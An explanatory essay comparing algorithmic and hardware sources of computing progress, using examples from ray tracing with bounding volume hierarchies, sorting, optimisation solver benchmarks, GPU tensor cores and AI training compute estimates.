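# Better Algorithms or Better Chips: Ray Tracing, Neural Upscaling and the Sources of Progress in AI

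## What makes a computation affordable

A computation is affordable when a machine can finish it within the time and money that someone is prepared to spend on it. Many useful computations became affordable only after years of being too slow or too expensive. For decades, video games could not draw reflections and shadows by following individual rays of light because each picture took too long, but since 2018 new graphics cards have made this an ordinary option. Training a program on a large part of the public internet would have been unaffordable twenty years ago, and several companies now do it routinely.

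Two kinds of advance can make a computation practical. A better algorithm (a step-by-step method for a computing task, independent of the machine that runs it) produces the same result in fewer steps, and a faster chip runs the same steps in less time. Often both arrive within a few years of each other, with the chip designed with the algorithm in mind or the reverse. It is then hard to work out how much of the speed-up came from each.

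Forecasts of AI progress depend on whether it comes from better algorithms or better chips. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argues that silicon transistors cannot get much smaller, so the most promising gains in computer performance now lie in software, algorithms and chip architecture. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI system's capabilities as the result of two inputs, the efficiency of its algorithms and its training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train it. Algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, the paper notes, and limits on electric power, capital or economic growth may hold compute back. AI developers have announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*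 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### Counting the work

A computer's central processor (CPU) carries out varied instructions very quickly, a few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Chip makers developed GPUs to draw images, which requires the same calculations for millions of pixels. Most AI now runs on GPUs or on chips that resemble them.

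The usual unit of computational work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. Teaching notes from the University of Washington give the example of multiplying two lists of ten numbers pair by pair and adding up the results, which takes ten multiplications and ten additions, or 20 FLOP. FLOPS, with a capital S, means FLOP per second and measures the speed of a machine rather than the size of a task.

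Matrix multiplication repeats the small example above many times. A matrix is a table of numbers, and each entry in the product of two matrices comes from pairing a row of the first with a column of the second, multiplying each pair and adding the results. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ FLOP, because the product has *n*² entries and each takes about 2*n* FLOP. Doubling *n* makes the work eight times larger.

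A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. To run it, a computer converts the input, such as a sentence or an image, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by tables of parameters, called matrices. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, consist almost entirely of matrix multiplications, according to course material from ENCCS, a Swedish supercomputing centre.

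Training sets a network's parameters. The computer runs the network on an example (the forward pass), measures the error, works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change to reduce it (the backward pass), and adjusts all the parameters slightly. It then repeats this with the next example. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass, so training on an example takes about three times as much computation as running the network on it. A forward pass needs roughly two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Training a language model therefore takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, the formula that appears in *DES-LOC* (2025). Training a network with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²¹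 FLOP.

### Running time as a fraction

One identity connects the size of a task to the time it takes:

$$\text{running time} = \frac{\text{operations needed}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{share of that peak actually used}}$$

A better algorithm reduces the number of operations a computation needs, and a better chip raises the peak speed at which they can run. The share of that peak in use depends on how well the particular algorithm fits the particular chip, so it can't be credited to either alone.

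Nvidia's H100, a GPU common in AI data centres, has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOPS in the 16-bit number format that AI developers use for training. At that speed, a task of one trillion FLOP would take about a millisecond. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, notes that the chip usually reaches only 80 to 85% of its claimed peak, so the task would take about 1.2 milliseconds.

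Engineers predict running times this way, and the least reliable input is nearly always the share of its peak speed that a chip will reach. *Characterizing Deep Learning Training Workloads on Alibaba-PAI* (2019) tested such a prediction on a computation of 1.56 trillion FLOP for an image-recognition network, using a GPU with a peak of 15 trillion FLOPS. The paper assumed that the chip would run at 70% of its peak and predicted 0.149 seconds. The computation took 0.126 seconds, so the chip had run at about 83% of its peak.

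That was a small miss, but a lecture by Chen (2025) in the MIT course *Software Performance Engineering* shows how large the effect can get. Chen multiplies two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, on a computer with a peak of 836 billion FLOPS, and changes only the program from one run to the next. The multiplication takes 2³⁷ (about 137 billion) FLOP.

| Version of the program | Running time (seconds) | Share of peak |
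|---|---|---|
| Plain loops in Python | 21,042 | 0.0008% |
| The same loops in C | 1,156 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 0.09% |
| Compiler set to optimise | 55 | 0.3% |
| All 18 processor cores at work | 3.0 | 5.4% |
| Matrices cut into ever smaller blocks | 1.3 | 12.6% |
| Compiler uses instructions that handle several numbers at once | 0.70 | 23% |
| Programmer writes those instructions by hand | 0.39 | 42% |

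The matrix multiplication went from taking nearly six hours to four tenths of a second, about 53,000 times faster, on the same chip and with the same amount of arithmetic. Chen warns that most programs leave less room for improvement than matrix multiplication does. Even so, someone who timed the first version on an old computer and the last on a new one would be badly wrong to credit the difference to the hardware.

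Much of the loss comes from waiting for data. A processor can do arithmetic far faster than it can fetch numbers from main memory, so it keeps recently used numbers in a small, fast store called a cache. The program in Chen's third row runs 6.5 times faster only because it accesses the numbers in an order that makes better use of the cache.

GPUs have the same problem on a larger scale. An H100 can do about 300 FLOP in the time it takes to load one byte from its memory. Multiplying two long lists of numbers pair by pair and adding up the results requires only half a FLOP for each byte loaded, so the arithmetic units would sit idle nearly all the time. Multiplying large matrices keeps them much busier, because each number is used in many operations once it is loaded. For two *n* × *n* matrices, the arithmetic grows with *n*³ and the data only with *n*². This is a big part of why neural networks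 are affordable.

Cutting the matrices into blocks, as in the sixth row of the table, is an algorithm, but it performs the same 2³⁷ operations as the plain loops. In the identity, it therefore raises the share of peak and leaves the operations needed unchanged. A chip maker can also raise the share of peak by giving a chip faster memory while leaving its peak alone. So the identity sorts speed-ups by which quantity changed, regardless of whether a programmer or a chip designer changed it.

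In AI training, engineers call this share model FLOPs utilisation, and published values vary a lot. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model trained on Nvidia's older A100 chips and reports an average of about 21% of peak for the main part of the training, but only about 8% in a later stage. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43% on H100s, a range that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses for its own estimates. Researchers from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft got 52% out of 3,072 A100s, or 163 trillion FLOPS per chip, for the largest model in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). That is about two and a half times as much arithmetic per second as EngGPT2 got from the same type of chip in its main stage, though the models differ. A datasheet alone is therefore a poor guide to training speed. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), which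 deals with training on the modest hardware that universities have, calls an assumption of 100% use unrealistic and measures training time directly.

Rearranging the identity also gives estimates of compute that a developer has not published. OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 GPU. Epoch AI multiplied that time by the chip's peak of 125 trillion FLOPS and by 0.3, the assumed share of that peak the chip achieved, and got 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 0.3 is a guess, so the total could easily be off by half.

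### Feasible within what budget?

Whether a running time is too long depends on the user's budget, not on the identity. Budgets differ enormously, even among people who produce images professionally.

A game running on a 4K screen at 60 frames a second has 1,000 ÷ 60 = 16.7 milliseconds to produce each frame. A 4K image is 3,840 pixels wide and 2,160 high, or about 8.3 million pixels, so the computer must deliver about 498 million pixels every second. A graphics chip with a peak of 100 trillion FLOPS, about what the largest cards for home users offer, could perform about 200,000 FLOP per pixel at full use and about 60,000 at 30% use. Games also do much work that is not floating-point arithmetic, so these figures only indicate the scale. The computer cannot prepare frames in advance to avoid the deadline, because each one depends on what the player does.

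Most games meet the deadline by using rasterisation. The scene consists of triangles, and the computer takes each triangle in turn, projects it onto the screen and colours the pixels it covers. In ray tracing, the computer instead follows a ray from the viewer's eye through each pixel into the scene, finds the first thing it hits, and may then send further rays towards the lamps or off a shiny surface. This produces reflections and shadows directly, whereas rasterisation needs separate tricks to imitate them. But the computer has to search for what each ray hits, and in a scene with a million triangles, checking a single ray against every one would exceed the allowance of 200,000 FLOP. A bounding volume hierarchy, a tree of nested boxes around the objects, lets the computer skip almost all of the triangles, and recent GPUs contain special circuits for searching that tree, which Nvidia calls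 RT cores.

Film studios can spend much longer on a frame than games can, because they compute each frame in advance and a large studio has thousands of processors working on different frames at the same time. In Foundry's *One billion assets*, a member of Pixar's team recalls that the first renders of the towers in *Coco* took 1,000 hours per frame, 216 million times as long as a game frame may take. The team told Foundry that fixing some bugs cut this to 450 hours, which the studio counted as a milestone. Smaller productions need much less time. Blender Studio gives a median of around three minutes per frame for *Charge*, a short film of about 3,200 frames.

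*Taming Render Times at Pixar* (Kanyuk and Emms, 2012) reported that the studio's images still took as long as ever to render despite decades of better computers and algorithms, because artists used all the time saved to add more detail. Render time per frame therefore does not show how much the computers and algorithms improved.

Games also have a fixed amount of computation available for each frame, and film-quality rendering exceeds it. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware judged in *We got a first look at Nvidia's DLSS 5* that conventionally rendering even some of a frame's pixels at Hollywood quality was well beyond the RTX 5090, a card that draws 575 watts. Nvidia's DLSS software works around this limit by using a neural network to estimate many of the pixels.

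The amount of computation available for training an AI model depends on how many chips the developer has and for how long. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% of peak perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so their owner can't do a training run that needs more than that this quarter. If someone finds a training method that needs a third of the operations, the owner can finish in 30 days. More often, the owner will do as Pixar does and use the same amount of time to make something better.

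Buying more chips also raises the peak in the identity, so computing power can grow without better hardware. Training compute for the leading models has grown four to five times a year since 2018, and Epoch AI attributes that growth to larger clusters, faster chips and longer training runs. Only the faster chips are an advance in hardware. Larger clusters and longer runs take money and time, and growth from them can run out.

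Meanwhile, better algorithms have kept reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that this requirement falls about threefold each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take only about 1,000 two years later. Hardware improves more slowly, with FLOP per dollar rising about 1.3 times a year according to the same paper. Any plan to limit AI by counting chips has to account for the faster algorithmic gains, because they keep increasing the number of chips worth monitoring.

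Researchers disagree about whether that rate would survive a halt in the growth of compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a "software feedback loop", in which AI systems find better algorithms, which make for better AI systems, without any new chips. It also allows that each round might bring less than the one before, so that progress levels off. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence against such a loop. It estimates, partly by extrapolating from small experiments, that most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes of method that help more when a developer has more compute. If that is right, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well.

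## Algorithmic improvement, or fewer operations for the same task

An algorithmic improvement is a new method that gets the same result from the same input in fewer operations. Its size is a ratio:

$$\text{improvement at size } n = \frac{\text{operations the old method needs}}{\text{operations the new method needs}}$$

Here *n* is the problem size, such as the number of triangles in a scene or names in a list. "Operations" includes comparisons and other steps as well as FLOP.

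This definition excludes methods that save work by accepting a less accurate answer, because those change the task. It also excludes methods that do the same operations faster, such as Chen's matrix blocks, though most programmers would call those an algorithmic improvement.

### Gains that grow with problem size

The obvious way to put a list of names in alphabetical order is to read through the whole list for the name that comes first, move it to the front, and repeat with the remaining names. For *n* names this takes about *n*²/2 comparisons, or half a million for a list of 1,000. With some care, a programmer can find both the first and the last remaining name in the same pass, which saves a quarter of the comparisons. Computer scientists call this a constant-factor gain because the fraction saved is the same for ten names as for ten million.

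Merge sort instead combines neighbouring names into sorted pairs, then the pairs into sorted fours, then the fours into eights, until one sorted list remains. Merging two sorted lists takes at most one comparison per name, because the next name must be at the front of one list or the other. Each round therefore takes about *n* comparisons. The number of rounds is log₂ *n*, the number of times 1 must double to reach *n*, so a thousand names take ten rounds and a million take twenty.

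Dropping the constant factors, as is usual in the field, leaves *n*² steps against *n* log₂ *n*.

| Problem size *n* | *n*² steps | *n* log₂ *n* steps | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 33 | 3 times |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 times |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 30 billion | 33 million times |

How much faster merge sort is therefore depends on the length of the list. The dropped constants also matter for short lists. If each step of merge sort took 20 times as long as a step of the obvious method, the obvious method would be faster for any list of fewer than about 140 names.

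A faster chip speeds up a method by the same factor at every input size, but it raises the largest size the method can handle by less when the number of steps grows steeply. With a budget of a billion steps, the *n*² method can handle about 32,000 names and the *n* log *n* method about 40 million. A chip that is 100 times faster raises the first number tenfold, to 316,000, and the second about eightyfold, to 3.2 billion.

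### The bounding volume hierarchy

Ray tracing, for example, became practical this way. In 1980 Turner Whitted of Bell Labs published a ray-tracing method for drawing reflections, refractions and shadows. His program spent at least three quarters of its time working out what each ray hit. The same year, Steven Rubin and Whitted described how to shorten this search with a tree of nested boxes, now called a bounding volume hierarchy, or BVH.

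To build the tree, the computer first finds the smallest box that contains every triangle in the scene. Six numbers describe a box: its lowest and highest positions along each of the three dimensions. The computer then divides the triangles into two groups, usually by cutting across one dimension, and fits a box around each group. It repeats this for each group until each has at most a handful of triangles. A scene of 1.1 million triangles needs about 20 rounds of halving, since 2²⁰ is roughly 1.05 million.

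To trace a ray, the computer walks down the tree from the top. It tests the ray against the two boxes inside the outermost one. If the ray misses a box, it must also miss everything in that box, so near the top of the tree one test can rule out half a million triangles. If the ray enters both boxes, the computer goes into the nearer one and puts the other on a list for later. At the bottom it tests the ray against the actual triangles and records the distance to the nearest hit. Then it returns to the list, discards every box that starts farther away than that hit, and searches the rest.

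Suppose that the ray enters exactly one of the two boxes at every level. The walk then takes 20 levels, with two box tests at each and a triangle test at the end. A box test needs about 12 FLOP and some comparisons, so the whole search takes around 500 FLOP. Testing all 1.1 million triangles would take more than 20 million FLOP even at 20 FLOP each, over a hundred times the 200,000 that a game can use per pixel at most. Real walks are longer, often several times longer, because boxes overlap and a ray can pass through many of them before it hits anything. But doubling the number of triangles still adds only about one level, so the tree saves more in larger scenes and almost nothing in a scene of eight triangles.

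How much longer the walk gets depends on where the computer makes the cuts. Rubin and Whitted left much of that arrangement to people. Jeffrey Goldsmith and John Salmon gave a way to automate it in 1987, and David MacDonald and Kellogg Booth developed the idea in 1990 into what graphics programmers call the surface area heuristic. It rests on a fact of geometry: if a random ray hits a box, the chance that it also hits a smaller box inside is the surface area of the smaller box divided by that of the larger. The expected cost of a cut is therefore

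$$\text{cost} = c_{\text{box}} + c_{\text{tri}}\left(\frac{A_1}{A}N_1 + \frac{A_2}{A}N_2\right)$$

where *A* is the surface area of the outer box, *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the areas of the two inner boxes, *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of triangles in them, and the two *c* terms are the costs of testing boxes and of testing a triangle. The computer tries a number of cuts and keeps the cheapest.

For example, suppose a corridor ten metres long, one metre wide and one metre high contains 1,000 triangles, of which 900 make up a statue filling the first metre. Cutting the triangles into two groups of 500 puts the cut through the statue, and the formula gives an average of 524 triangle tests per ray. Cutting just behind the statue lowers the average to 219. The groups are then very unequal, but most rays that enter the corridor miss the statue's small box and skip its 900 triangles at once.

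The computer has to build the tree before it can trace any rays with it. Each round of cutting handles every triangle at least once, so 20 rounds on 1.1 million triangles take at least 22 million visits, roughly the work of tracing 20 rays without a tree. A 4K frame needs at least 8.3 million rays, so if the scene stays still, the tree almost immediately saves more work than it took to build. The tree also takes up memory. With one triangle in each of the smallest boxes, it has about 2.2 million boxes, which fill more than 50 megabytes at 24 bytes each.

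Movement is harder to handle. When a character in a game moves, the boxes no longer fit, and the computer has 16.7 milliseconds to fix them and draw the frame. It can keep the old tree and recalculate the boxes from the bottom up, which takes one visit per box instead of 20 rounds. But as the triangles move away from their original neighbours, the boxes grow and overlap, so each ray needs more tests, and eventually building a new tree takes less computation. Games also reduce the work by giving each object its own tree and building a small tree over the objects, so a car driving past changes only the small one. Nvidia's RT cores search the trees faster, but the computer still has to update them.

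### How often algorithms improve

A famous success like the BVH is poor evidence about algorithms in general. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied a much wider range. They compared the courses of 20 leading computer science programmes, picked the eleven most common subjects, and went through 57 textbooks, one prominent textbook for each subject and decade since the 1960s where one existed.

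Sherry and Thompson grouped all the algorithms that solve the same textbook problem into an algorithm family. They kept a family only if at least one research paper had addressed its problem, which removed classroom puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. This left 113 families with about eight algorithms each, and they traced the history of these algorithms through more than 1,137 research papers.

They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the family's worst-case order of growth, for example from *n*² to *n* log *n*. One family that improved searches a list of positive and negative numbers for the run of neighbouring entries with the largest total, a task that comes up in genetics. Ulf Grenander's first solution, in 1977, added up every possible run separately, which takes on the order of *n*³ steps. He then cut this to *n*², and Michael Shamos to *n* log *n*. In 1982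 Jay Kadane found that one pass through the list is enough if the computer keeps a running total and resets it to zero whenever it falls below zero. For a list of a million numbers, going from *n*³ to *n* reduces the number of steps roughly a trillionfold.

Sherry and Thompson compared the average yearly improvement in each family with the growth in the speed of ordinary processors between 1978 and 2017, as measured by a standard set of test programs. They did this at three problem sizes for the 110 families where a comparison made sense.

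| | *n* = 1,000 | *n* = 1 million | *n* = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families that improved faster than hardware | 18% | 30% | 43% |
| Median improvement per year | 6% | 15% | 28% |

Even at a billion items, most algorithm families improved more slowly than chips did. The median family outpaced them only once problems reached about a trillion items.

Improvement varied widely around these medians. Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even on large problems. Some of them already had the best possible algorithm, and others had attracted little research or remained too slow to be practical. At the other end, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Their first algorithms were mostly exponential, meaning that each added item multiplies the work, and a later algorithm removed that growth. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, compares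 exponential problems to guessing the combination of a lock, which is tedious with four dials but impossible with fifty, even with any realistic increase in guessing speed.

An average yearly rate can mislead because algorithms improve in occasional jumps. A typical algorithm family had one or two improvements in its whole history, sometimes enormous ones, while processors got faster fairly smoothly. Researchers improved 34% of known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. Sherry and Thompson do not know why the rate fell, but they suggest that some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit, that the easy discoveries were gone, or that researchers had moved to approximate methods.

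The study covers only exact algorithms with exact solutions, where the problem has a precise statement and the method guarantees the right answer. That leaves out methods such as finding the edges of objects in a photograph, and it makes the percentages of little use for understanding the training of neural networks, which has no guaranteed best answer. The study also doesn't count spreading the same work over many processors or using less memory. It measures algorithms by their worst case, and someone can always devise a scene in which a ray enters every box, so that the BVH saves nothing. The study therefore doesn't count the BVH as an improvement, although it is one of the most useful algorithms in computer graphics.

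The 43% also depends on the choice of problem size. Nobody in 1975 had a computer that could sort a billion items, so the figure describes what the improvements are worth to someone with a billion items today, not what users gained at the time. Dropping the constants would exaggerate the improvements if newer algorithms tended to have much larger ones, but Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full step counts of the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families and found almost the same improvements. One exception they name is the fast matrix multiplication algorithm that Coppersmith and Winograd published in 1990, whose constants are so large that, as far as they know, nobody has ever implemented it.

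### The 43,000-fold claim

Before this study, one figure from linear programming dominated discussion of the subject. In 2010 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of senior scientists that advises the US president, cited it as evidence that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had.

A linear program is a problem of choosing the best values for many quantities within given limits, where the goal and the limits are all weighted sums of those quantities. A factory might use one to decide how much of each product to make each day with the machines and materials it has. The permitted plans form a solid with flat faces, and if a best plan exists, at least one corner of the solid is a best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring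 corner until no neighbour is better.

The council's example came from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert at the Zuse Institute Berlin. *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware*, a thread on a question-and-answer site for sceptics, reproduces the passage. Grötschel took a production-planning model that would have needed 82 years to solve in 1988, with the computers and algorithms of the day. By 2003 it took about a minute, roughly 43 million times less. He credited a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. The New York Times picked the claim up, and Ed Lazowska, who had co-chaired the working group behind the report, told the paper that algorithms "make even the exponential gains of Moore's Law look trivial", according to UW CSE's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011). (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors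 on a chip doubles about every two years.)

The number appears to come from a measurement by Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and Gurobi, two of the leading commercial programs for such problems, known as solvers. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015) describes his test on a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In 2002, he ran the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4 processor, and it took 29.8 days to solve the model. On the same type of processor, the 1997 version took an hour and a half and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version.

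Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives just under 82 years. If this is Grötschel's model, then the factor of 43,000 was measured with the processor held fixed, and the 82 years was extrapolated from it using a rough figure for hardware.

Bixby adds that all three versions used Dantzig's primal simplex method. The general method had not changed since 1947, but the program had become tens of thousands of times faster. Such gains usually come from choosing better corners to move to, simplifying the model beforehand and skipping arithmetic on zeros, which make up nearly all of the 636 billion entries in a table of this size. These changes all reduce the number of operations, so they count as algorithmic improvements under the definition above. Sherry and Thompson's rule would not count them, because the worst case of the simplex method is unchanged. But running times alone don't show how much of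 a speedup comes from fewer operations and how much from better use of the processor's cache, so part of the 43,500-fold gain may be of the same kind as the gain from Chen's reordered loops.

The main objection, raised by Sherry and Thompson and in the thread on the sceptics' site, is that one model proves very little. The answer in that thread points out that the council itself had offered the case as "just one example". There is good reason to think it overstates typical algorithmic gains. In an earlier survey of linear programming from 1987 to 2001, Bixby concluded that machines and algorithms had each become about 1,000 times faster. That would make typical algorithmic gains about equal to hardware gains over nearly the same years, and less than a fortieth of the gain in the planning model. Model size probably explains part of the difference. Bixby and his colleagues found an average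 speed-up of 2.3 between 1997 and 2001, but more than 20 for models with over 500,000 constraints.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that people tend to write about the algorithms that have improved most, sometimes to make a point. She therefore trusts competitions more than surveys of past successes, and problems chosen before the progress happened more than those chosen afterwards. Across the areas she examined, including chess programs, gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

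### Solvers from 2001 to 2020

Grötschel also cited a 30,000-fold algorithmic gain between 1991 and 2008 in mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with the added requirement that some quantities, such as the number of lorries a company buys, be whole numbers. This requirement makes the problem much harder. The solver first ignores it and solves the ordinary linear program. If the answer includes 3.5 lorries, the solver creates two new problems, one with at most three lorries and one with at least four, and solves those in turn. The branches multiply, so the solver's main task is to prove early that most of them cannot contain the best answer. A better method for doing this can eliminate almost all the branches.

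Bixby estimated that these solvers sped up by a factor of over 1.1 million between 1991 and 2015 on a fixed machine. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites an estimate of 780,000 for the same period. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes speed doubling every 13 months over 21 years on a benchmark of 1,892 problems, which is a factor of nearly 700,000.

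These numbers depend heavily on the method of measurement. Bixby calculated a 29,530-fold improvement between the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX by multiplying the gains from each version to the next. Andrea Lodi compared the same two versions directly and found an average improvement of 67.9 times. Time limits probably account for much of the difference. Lodi's runs stopped after 30,000 seconds, so a run that would have taken a year was counted as about eight hours. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within that limit, against 67% for the 2007 version.

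Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one, because a user with a hard problem would use whichever program suited it best.

To measure the hardware separately, they ran unchanged code on a surviving Pentium III, a processor from around 2000, and on a modern Intel chip. On 16 network problems, the average running time fell from 1,146 seconds to 56, according to the table in Koch and colleagues' slides. A second test on 33 linear programs gave almost the same speedup.

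| | Linear programming | Mixed-integer programming |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from hardware | about 20 times | about 20 times |
| Gain from algorithms | about 9 times | about 50 times |
| Combined gain | about 180 times | about 1,000 times |

Hardware contributed more than algorithms to linear programming over these two decades, whereas the council's example suggested the opposite for the fifteen years before 2003. Bixby wrote in 2015 that there had been little progress on linear programming since 2004, so the council's number came from the end of an exceptional period.

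The averages cover only the problems that both sets of solvers could finish within a day, which were 105 of the 339 mixed-integer problems. Including the failures would make the gain depend heavily on how they were counted. When Koch and colleagues counted each unsolved problem in the newest benchmark set as taking exactly the time limit, the gain was a factor of 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. When they used a common scoring rule that counts each failure as 100 times the time limit, it reached 8,125. They preferred to report the factor of 50 and, separately, that every old solver failed on 149 of the 240 problems in that set, even with a day on a modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149 problems.

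The speedup varies just as much between individual problems. Counting hardware and algorithms together, one problem in their comparison ran 57 times faster and another 43,725 times faster. On the second problem, the old solver had to examine 28,354 branches, while the new one found the solution at the first. An argument based on that problem alone could overstate progress.

The factors of 9 and 50 may be somewhat too high as measures of algorithmic improvement alone. Developers had tuned the new solvers on some of the same benchmark problems. The new solvers could also use all eight cores of the modern processor, while most of the old ones could use only one. Koch and colleagues counted that gain as algorithmic, but Sherry and Thompson would have left it out. However, the averages exclude the problems that only the new solvers could finish, which strongly understates the improvement.

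The study also gives a rough idea of what faster chips alone would have done for the old solvers. On the modern computer, the old solvers took between two and 24 hours on only 14 problems. A machine twelve times faster would have brought those 14 within a two-hour limit, but done little for the great majority of the problems that the old solvers could not finish in a day. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020), a similar experiment on solvers for logical formulas, also found that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Koch and colleagues expect further gains to become harder, since each new idea now helps a smaller share of problems.

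## Hardware improvement, in general chips and in specialised ones

The twentyfold hardware gain that Koch and colleagues measured came from ordinary processors that were not designed for optimisation solvers. Chip makers made almost every program run faster by putting more and smaller transistors on each chip. They can also add a circuit that does one kind of work very fast, such as multiplying matrices, but programs that do little of that work gain almost nothing from it.

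### Smaller transistors

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a processor has billions of them wired into circuits for arithmetic, storage and control. When a manufacturer makes transistors smaller, more of them fit on the same area and each needs less energy to switch. For decades the energy per switch fell in proportion to the transistor's area, so a chip with twice as many transistors ran no hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. It ended in the mid-2000s, according to *Arch2030* (2016), a report on the future of chip design. Transistors have kept shrinking since then, but a chip using all of them at once can now produce more heat than its cooling can remove.

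*The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019) estimates how much power limits reduce the gains from larger chips with smaller transistors. A very large chip of 800 square millimetres, made on a 5-nanometre process, could in principle do about 1,000 times as much work per second as a small chip made on the older 45-nanometre process. With a limit of 800 watts, the estimate falls to about 300 times, because many of the transistors have to stay switched off.

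Engineers call the switched-off part of a chip dark silicon, and it makes specialised circuits more attractive. A phone can carry a circuit that only decodes video and turn it on only to play a film. The circuit takes up area but uses little power when idle. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024) describes this as trading chip area for power efficiency.

### Where special circuits get their speed

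To multiply two lists of numbers pair by pair and add up the results, a general processor usually runs a loop. For each pair, it fetches and decodes the instructions, adds one to a counter, checks whether the list has ended and jumps back to the start of the loop. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a textbook, calls this extra work "in some sense wasted", because the user only wanted the multiplications and additions.

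Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimates in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) that a GPU uses 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch and decode one instruction and collect the numbers it operates on. The table compares this overhead with the energy used for the arithmetic itself, in a 16-bit number format.

| What one instruction does | Operations | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead (picojoules) | Overhead as share of total |
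|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and one addition | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 95% |
| Four of each | 8 | 6 | 30 | 83% |
| Multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third | 128 | 110 | 30 | 21% |

The matrix instruction cuts the energy per operation from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, although the arithmetic is the same. Nvidia introduced it in 2017 and calls the circuits that carry it out tensor cores. A CPU has far more overhead, since it also guesses which instruction will come next and discards work when the guess is wrong. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 100 times as much energy on a CPU as on a GPU.

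Special circuits also do many operations at the same time. Leaving out the circuitry for guessing makes room for more arithmetic units, but the extra units help only when the operations do not depend on each other's results. Matrix multiplication suits these circuits well because they can compute each entry of the product separately.

Using numbers with fewer binary digits, or bits, also saves energy. A chip multiplies two numbers much as a person does by hand, multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other, so halving the bits in both numbers cuts the energy for a multiplication to about a quarter.

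Finally, the designer can keep the data close to the arithmetic. Dally said in a lecture in Singapore in May 2026 that, as a rule of thumb, reading a number from a small memory next to the arithmetic units takes about 5 picojoules, reading it from a large memory spread across the chip takes about 50, and reading it from memory off the chip takes about ten times more again. Nearly all of this energy goes into moving the data. The designer of a special circuit knows the order in which the circuit will need the numbers, so each number can pass straight from one unit to its neighbour instead of going back to memory.

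Together, these savings can cut the energy per operation by a factor of up to 10,000 compared with software on a general chip, according to *Arch2030*. But the specialised circuit can't be used for anything else, and a new algorithm may make it useless. It also takes a lot of work to design. The transcript of Dally's lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), puts the effort for a new GPU at 3,000 person-years.

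Dally argued that a designer should specialise a chip only where it gains something. Every chip needs a fixed ratio of memory speed to arithmetic speed, and any ratio will suit some programs better than others. But a circuit that could only multiply matrices of size 8 would run many programs badly and save nothing.

### Amdahl's law

A special circuit speeds up only the part of a task that uses it. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the argument in 1967 that now bears his name. If a part of a task takes a share *p* of the original time, and that part becomes *s* times faster, the whole task speeds up by

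$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If tracing rays takes half the time of a game frame, and a new unit traces them ten times faster, then *p* is 0.5, *s* is 10, and the frame speeds up by 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times. In a frame of 16.7 milliseconds, ray tracing falls from 8.3 milliseconds to 0.8, but everything else still takes 8.3. Even a unit that traced rays instantly could only double the speed of the frame.

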